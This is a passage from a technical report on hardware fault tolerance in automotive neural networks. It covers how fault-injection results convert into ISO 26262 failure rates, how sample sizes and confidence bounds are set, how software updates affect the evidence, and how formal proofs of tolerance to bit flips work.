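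The public cases are also a biased sample, because companies rarely publish failed attempts. A company that could not qualify a chip may still want to sell a product that contains it, and its agreement with the chip maker may forbid it to explain what went wrong. Daedalean had less to lose because it had already chosen FPGAs, yet its objections stayed confidential for more than two and a half years. The runway-sign and ADIMA studies did not depend on an authority's approval, so they could not fail as a commercial project can. Nobody can estimate from these cases how often attempts to qualify neural-network hardware succeed, or how often hardware faults cause them to fail.

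## What a fault-injection study must show to count as evidence

A fault-injection experiment usually yields a percentage, such as the share of injected faults that changed the network's output. A carmaker that wants credit in its safety case for the faults its network tolerates has to convert that percentage into a failure rate in FIT, which it can compare with the limit for a safety goal.

### From injected faults to a failure rate

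The table lists the steps in between. Those marked "inferred" follow from what the hardware metrics require when the function is learned, and do not come from a standard.

| Step | What the study has to show | Basis | What published studies usually supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault model | The injected faults resemble those that occur in the chip | ISO 26262, Part 11 | Single flipped bits, often without a justification |
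| Raw fault rate | How often each kind of fault occurs in each part of the chip | ISO 26262, Parts 5 and 11 | No rate, or a rate from a different chip |
| Inputs | The test images include the difficult scenes that the car will meet | Inferred | Random images from a public collection |
| Dangerous output | Which wrong outputs could violate the safety goal | ISO 26262, Part 5; how to apply it to a network is inferred | A changed top answer or lost accuracy |
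| Coverage | What share of the dangerous faults the safety mechanisms control, with a confidence bound | ISO 26262 for the coverage; the bound is inferred | A percentage whose margin covers only the sampling of faults |
| Residual rate | The remaining dangerous faults stay within the limit | ISO 26262, Part 5 | Seldom calculated |

Part 11 of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) gives much more help with estimating failure rates than with fault injection. It has about 26 pages on failure rates, but only about two on fault injection in general and one on simulating faults in digital components.

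### Fault models and raw fault rates

Some studies inject only a narrow range of faults. *AFarePart* flips only the least significant bits of integer weights and leaves out permanent faults. A particle is just as likely to flip the top bit of an 8-bit weight, which changes the value 128 times as much as flipping the lowest bit. A network that tolerates flips in the least significant bits may therefore not tolerate a flip in the top bit.

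In *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2021) mostly flipped the sign bit and the eight exponent bits of 32-bit floating-point numbers, because flips in the fraction bits had no relevant effect. In the image classifier ResNet-50, 1.8% of the tests with a wrong weight ended in a misclassification. If all 32 bits are equally likely to flip, the share for random flips is 1.8% × 9/32, or about 0.5%. For a weight memory with a raw fault rate of 1,000 FIT, the uncorrected figure would give 18 FIT, which is above the ASIL D limit of 10 FIT, and the corrected figure would give 5 FIT, which is below it. Readers can make this correction only because the researchers reported which bits they flipped.

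The same study presents a prototype safety case, with goals for detecting errors, limiting their effects and weighing their severity. It treats the probability of a soft error as a fixed property of the system. That is reasonable for comparing protective measures, but a carmaker would still have to supply the soft error rate to calculate a failure rate.

A fault rate has to come from the same kind of hardware it is applied to. *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026) notes that fault rates from FPGA experiments do not translate directly to finished accelerator chips, because the ways of injecting faults differ. Rates for random faults also don't cover faults that an attacker causes, which *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (2026) treats as a separate problem.

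### Test images and dangerous outputs

The choice of images can change the result as much as the choice of faults. Ahmadilivani and colleagues also ran the vision transformers ViT and Swin on Nvidia graphics processors in a neutron beam, using a batch of 32 images in each test. Neutrons changed the classification of images that the network had classified correctly but with low confidence 7.8 times as often as that of random images, and 22 times as often in one comparison.

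Scaled to sea level, the failure rate averaged about 11 FIT on low-confidence images, compared with 1.9 FIT for Swin and 0.7 FIT for ViT on random images. The same processor could therefore meet or miss a 10 FIT limit depending on the test images. The exact ratios between these rates are uncertain, because the average neutron dose implies only about 27 changed classifications per low-confidence test and fewer than five per random-image test. The team's software simulations used far more images and showed the same trend.

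Beam tests cannot cover every image. Testing each of the 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set for one hour in the beam would take 5.7 years. Developers have to choose the images deliberately and weight the results by how often each kind of scene occurs on the road.

They also have to decide which wrong outputs are dangerous, and the driving simulations showed that lost accuracy is a poor guide. Suppose one fault makes a network miss every cyclist, and cyclists are 2% of the objects in the test set. Another makes it confuse vans with lorries in 10% of cases. The second fault reduces accuracy five times as much, but the first is far more likely to kill someone. *From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026) calculates the expected squared error in a network's output after bit flips, which is even further from a safety goal, because a small error in the score for a pedestrian may matter more than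 a large error in the score for a distant tree.

Geissler and colleagues used images from traffic cameras, grouped the types of road user, and treated some confusions between groups as more severe than others. However, they included only images that the network had classified correctly without faults, and they didn't simulate how a car would react.

For emergency braking, a definition of failure tied to the safety goal might be that the network misses a pedestrian in the car's path for so long that the car can no longer stop in time. Testing this requires a model of the brakes and video sequences with known distances and speeds, not just single photographs.

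### Confidence bounds on a 1,000 FIT part

Suppose a part has a raw fault rate of 1,000 FIT, and a study injects faults in proportion to how often they really occur. Each percentage point of faults that prove dangerous adds 10 FIT to the dangerous failure rate. Many campaigns choose their sample size for a margin of error of one percentage point, which in this example equals the ASIL D limit of 10 FIT. Li and colleagues injected 3,000 faults per component and report margins of 0.11 to 0.34 percentage points, which would be 1.1 to 3.4 FIT here.

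The usual sample-size formula assumes that about half the faults do harm. If few or none do, the same number of injections gives a much tighter bound. When a share p of all faults is dangerous, the probability that n random injections all turn out harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the share is below p, the developer needs this probability to be at most 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

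For p = 1%, this gives 2.996 / 0.01005 = 298.1, so the study needs 299 injections without a dangerous outcome. The table shows this and other cases, assuming that no safety mechanism removes any of the dangerous faults:

| Injections | Dangerous outcomes | Upper bound on the dangerous share (95% confidence) | Upper bound on the residual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 1.0% | 10 FIT |
| 299 | 1 | 1.6% | 16 FIT |
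| 998 | 0 | 0.3% | 3 FIT |
| 2,995 | 0 | 0.1% | 1 FIT |
| 2,995 | 5 | 0.35% | 3.5 FIT |

A run of 299 injections with no dangerous outcome is enough only if the part may use up the whole failure-rate limit. If the carmaker allots the part 3 FIT, the study needs 998 injections with no dangerous outcome. A developer who sees one dangerous outcome can't start again and report only the next run without one, because with enough attempts almost any chip would pass.

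The strength of the evidence depends on the number of independent faults tested, not the number of runs. In their tests of weight faults, Geissler and colleagues ran each of 500 fault configurations on 1,000 images, which gives 500,000 runs but only 500 independent faults. If none of the 500 had been dangerous, the bound would have been 0.6%, or 6 FIT. Treating every run as a separate fault would give 0.006 FIT, which is a thousand times too low.

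### Why the sample must match physical fault rates

These bounds hold only if the study samples faults in proportion to their physical rates. In the earlier example, the control registers accounted for 50 of the accelerator's 1,000 FIT, or 5%. Suppose they contain only 0.1% of the chip's bits, and half of their faults are dangerous. The true dangerous rate is then at least 25 FIT. A tool that picks bits at random would put only about three of 2,995 injections into these registers. If every other fault is harmless, the study has a 22% chance of finding nothing dangerous and reporting a rate below 1 FIT. If it sampled in proportion to the fault rates, about 150 injections would hit the control registers, and it would almost certainly find dangerous faults.

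A study that injects faults only into the memory, which accounts for 800 FIT, provides no evidence about the other 200 FIT, however many faults it injects.

Developers can avoid this by testing each part separately, multiplying each bound by the part's raw fault rate and adding the results. If 299 injections into each of the memory, the arithmetic units and the control registers are all harmless, the total bound is 8 + 1.5 + 0.5 = 10 FIT. To have 95% confidence in all three bounds at once, developers need 406 harmless injections in each part.

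*Whose fault is it*, a conference paper on ISO 26262 analysis, proposes a compatible method that estimates the standard's metrics from a random sample of transient faults, to an accuracy the user chooses. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026) instead suggests training a program to pick each new fault by how much it is likely to add to the measured coverage, because testing every fault on a complex chip is impractical. This could reveal weaknesses sooner, but the chosen faults are not a random sample, so the formula above does not apply to them.

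Random sampling doesn't correct a poor model of the hardware. Ahmadilivani and colleagues estimated the vulnerability of one type of arithmetic unit at 5% to 87%, depending on the level at which they modelled it. That difference is far larger than the sampling error at any level.

### Should the network's own masking count?

Most flipped bits have no important effect, and some engineers would class these faults as safe. Li and colleagues call image networks "naturally highly resilient", but warn that a single transient fault can cause a safety violation. They recommend protecting only the most sensitive circuits. They calculated that hardening selected latches would make latch failures 100 times rarer and add about 20% to latch area. This is possible only because the network masks most faults in the other latches.

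Excluding masked faults is routine for ordinary chips. *Complex Safety Mechanisms Require Interoperability For Validation And Final Metrics* lists several ways to shorten a fault campaign, including identifying faults that will not propagate and using architecture vulnerability factors, which estimate how often a fault in a circuit affects the program's result.

The opposing view is that coverage should hold for any network the chip might run. No one prominent seems to have argued for this in print, but it suits chip makers, who usually have no particular network on which to measure masking. New Electronics' *Hardware progress* explains that chip makers must still show enough fault protection for the ASIL of the application.

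The figures that Li and colleagues compiled show how much depends on the network. The last column applies each share to a part with a raw fault rate of 1,000 FIT:

| Network | Number format | Faults that reach the output | Resulting rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NiN, image classifier | 32-bit floating point | 1.62% | 16.2 FIT |
| NiN, image classifier | 16-bit floating point | 0.28% | 2.8 FIT |
| AlexNet, image classifier | 32-bit floating point | 0.38% | 3.8 FIT |
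| AlexNet, image classifier | 16-bit floating point | 0.32% | 3.2 FIT |
| DAVE, driving network | 32-bit fixed point | 0.12% | 1.2 FIT |

Changing the number format takes NiN from above the ASIL D limit to well below it, but makes little difference to AlexNet. The figure for DAVE comes from a different injection method, so it isn't directly comparable. A developer could claim credit for masking in one network and one format, but would have to test the next version before claiming the same credit for it.

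Error correction and duplication work for any network, but the coverage of a range check depends on the network and its data. Geissler and colleagues recorded the largest normal activation in each layer of ResNet-50. These maxima ranged from about 1 to 45 for ImageNet photographs, but only from 1 to 19 for traffic-camera images. If a developer retrained the network on the traffic images but kept the ImageNet limits, the check could let through values more than twice as large as any normal one. Li and colleagues tested a similar check, with an extra 10% margin for unseen images. It caught 92.5% of the faults that would have changed the network's answer, but this figure would have to be measured again after retraining.

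The two approaches can be combined. In the earlier example, the chip's mechanisms left 20 FIT of missed faults, and the network had to tolerate 85% of them to reach 3 FIT. A sample of 200 missed faults would be enough to show this even if 20 were dangerous, because the upper bound on the dangerous share would be about 14%, below the 15% allowed. Relying on masking alone would take 998 injections with no dangerous outcomes.

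The sample must then come from the faults that the mechanisms miss, and the network may mask those less often. For one detector in the earlier beam tests, the share of silent errors that changed a detection rose from 8% to 61% when error-correcting memory was turned on. If 61% of the remaining faults changed a detection, masking would reduce the 20 FIT only to about 12. A tolerance measured by flipping single weights therefore can't be applied to the faults that remain after error correction.

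There is a stronger case for basing the chip's main protection on coverage that does not depend on the network, because that coverage still holds after retraining. Masking can reasonably count towards the rest if the developer measures it on the right faults and the network does not change.

### What a software update invalidates

Carmakers update their networks often, and each update can change which faults matter. *From Arithmetic to Logic* finds that lower precision and sparsity (more zero weights) reduce the expected error from flipped bits. Compression may therefore make a network more tolerant of faults, but a developer cannot assume this for the outputs that matter to safety. Geissler and colleagues note that their activation limits depend on the data set, and that this generally affects the safety argument.

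Neither study lays down how much a developer has to repeat. The following division is an inference from the steps above:

| Change | Evidence that should remain valid | Evidence to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New weights, same network design and chip | Raw fault rates, coverage of error correction and duplication | Dangerous share, activation limits |
| Compressed network or new number format | Raw fault rate per bit, coverage of error correction | Dangerous share, activation limits, number of bits in use |
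| Same network in a new driving environment | Coverage of error correction and duplication | Dangerous share on the new scenes, raw fault rates if temperature or altitude differs |
| New chip | Test scenes, definition of a dangerous output | Nearly everything else |

Measuring the dangerous share again takes a lot of computation. Suppose the developer tests 299 faults, each on the 1,825 images needed in the stop sign example, for a total of 545,675 inferences. This would take about nine hours with the array equations that Pappalardo and colleagues used, or longer for a large detector. On the NVDLA emulator, it would take 531 days. A carmaker that issues monthly updates could use only the faster method, which leaves out the control signals.

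Reusing the same faults makes it easy to compare two versions of a network. But if the developers adjust the new version until it tolerates those faults, the result no longer shows how well it tolerates faults in general. The final test therefore needs a fresh random sample of faults.

### Faults that build up and scenes that rarely occur

Most campaigns inject one fault at a time, which is realistic for a 1,000 FIT part but not for a large unprotected memory. The aircraft memory in the earlier radiation estimate had an upset every 208 hours at cruise altitude, so after 1,000 hours without being reloaded it would contain about five wrong weights.

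Ahmadilivani and colleagues flipped several bits at once in a simulated arithmetic unit. One flip caused an error in 5.3% of the tests, two flips in 10.5% and six in 22.8%. If the flips acted independently, the rates would be about 10.3% for two and 28% for six, so the flips did not make each other worse, as in the earlier tests with several faults. Wrong weights may behave differently, and the OpenPilot experiments found pairs of flips that made a simulated car crash. The simplest solution is to reload the weights often enough that two errors rarely coincide, and to state the reload interval in the safety case.

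Rare scenes are harder to account for. Suppose a wrong weight is dangerous in only one frame out of 10,000, perhaps when someone in a wheelchair crosses at dusk. A random test set of 1,000 images has a 90% chance of containing no such frame, so the study would probably class the fault as safe. But a car camera running at 30 frames per second records 108,000 frames an hour, so a wrong weight that stays in memory for an hour would be present for about 11 dangerous frames on average. A flipped activation affects only one frame, so its chance of coinciding with a dangerous one is 1 in 10,000.

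For faults that persist, developers therefore need to add rare scenes to the test set and account for how long the fault lasts. They can add only scenes they have thought of, and there is no established way to bound the danger from the others.

### Formal proofs of tolerance to bit flips

A formal proof covers every fault of a certain kind and every input within a certain range, so it doesn't rely on sampling. In *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) present BFAVerifier, a tool for networks with integer weights of 4 to 8 bits. They designed it for deliberate attacks, but a proof that no flip in a weight can break a property holds whatever causes the flip.

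If a weight is stored as 85 (binary 01010101), flipping one bit turns it into 84, 87, 81, 93, 69, 117, 21 or −43. The tool covers these values with two ranges, one positive and one negative, instead of testing each value. It calculates how far the output of each layer could move as the weight varies within its range. If the final output cannot break the property, the weight is safe. Otherwise the tool splits the range and tries again. If that also fails, it turns to an exact optimisation problem, which either completes the proof, finds a harmful flip or runs out of time. In one set of tests with 8-bit weights, the range calculation took about 15 hours of processor time, compared with 488 hours for checking each possible change separately.

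Zhang and colleagues applied the tool to small networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 neurons and about 13,000 parameters. The team started with 55 combinations of a network and a safety property that they could prove on fault-free hardware. They then allowed any one parameter to change by up to one, two or four bits, which made 165 tasks. For each property, the range calculation proved on average between 98.0% and 99.9% of the parameters safe. But in 133 of the 165 tasks, the tool found a change to a single parameter that broke the property. It proved that no such change existed in 14 tasks and ran out of time in the other 18.

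Whether this result is good depends on the rule the developer has to meet. If every parameter in a 1,000 FIT weight memory is equally likely to be hit, a proof covering 98% of them leaves at most 20 FIT of faults that could violate the property, and a proof covering 99.9% leaves at most 1 FIT. These bounds have no sampling error and would be well suited to an FMEDA. But in an aircraft, where no single failure may cause a catastrophe, one harmful flip rules out an unprotected design. The developer could then use the tool's list of unproven parameters to decide which ones to protect.

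The researchers checked every parameter in networks with up to about 130,000 parameters, the largest of which recognise handwritten digits. For two of these digit-recognition networks, both with ReLU activations, the tool proved 612 of 720 tasks, found a harmful change in 20 and reached the one-hour time limit on the other 88. Each proof covers one test image or a small region around it. The researchers also tested networks with up to 6 million parameters, but checked only a random sample of up to 100 weights and 100 biases per layer. An object detector with 100 million parameters is about 770 times as large as the biggest network they checked in full. The proofs cover only stored parameters, not accumulators or control registers.

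*NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) proves that a digit-recognition network can tolerate small changes in many weights at once. The network has about 1.6 million weights, but only one layer's weights could change at a time. When every weight in one of the layers could move by up to 0.2% of the layer's weight range, the tool proved the classification safe for 69 of 100 images, compared with 13 for an earlier method. The result for the other 31 is unknown. A change of 0.2% corresponds to the rounding error of 8-bit weights. The proofs therefore cover rounding but not bit flips, because flipping even the lowest bit of an 8-bit weight moves it by about 0.4% of the range, and flipping the top bit moves it by about half the range.

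Proofs that cover many uncertain weights also face a theoretical obstacle. Ordinary verification treats only the input as unknown, so the equations are linear within each linear piece of the network. If the weights are unknown too, the equations contain products of two unknowns. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, proved that the problem is then as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. This holds even for networks without non-linear functions, and even if each weight can vary only slightly. Standard verification tools therefore can't be extended to this case just by adding the weights as variables.

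The theorem applies to weights that vary continuously, as in analogue accelerators, and Wurm leaves open how hard the problem is with only one uncertain weight. A flipped bit in a digital memory is easier because it can produce only a few values, which a tool can check one by one. But if two weights can be wrong, a network of 130,000 parameters has 8.4 billion pairs to check. Wurm notes that parameter memory is now protected by redundancy and error-correcting codes rather than verification.
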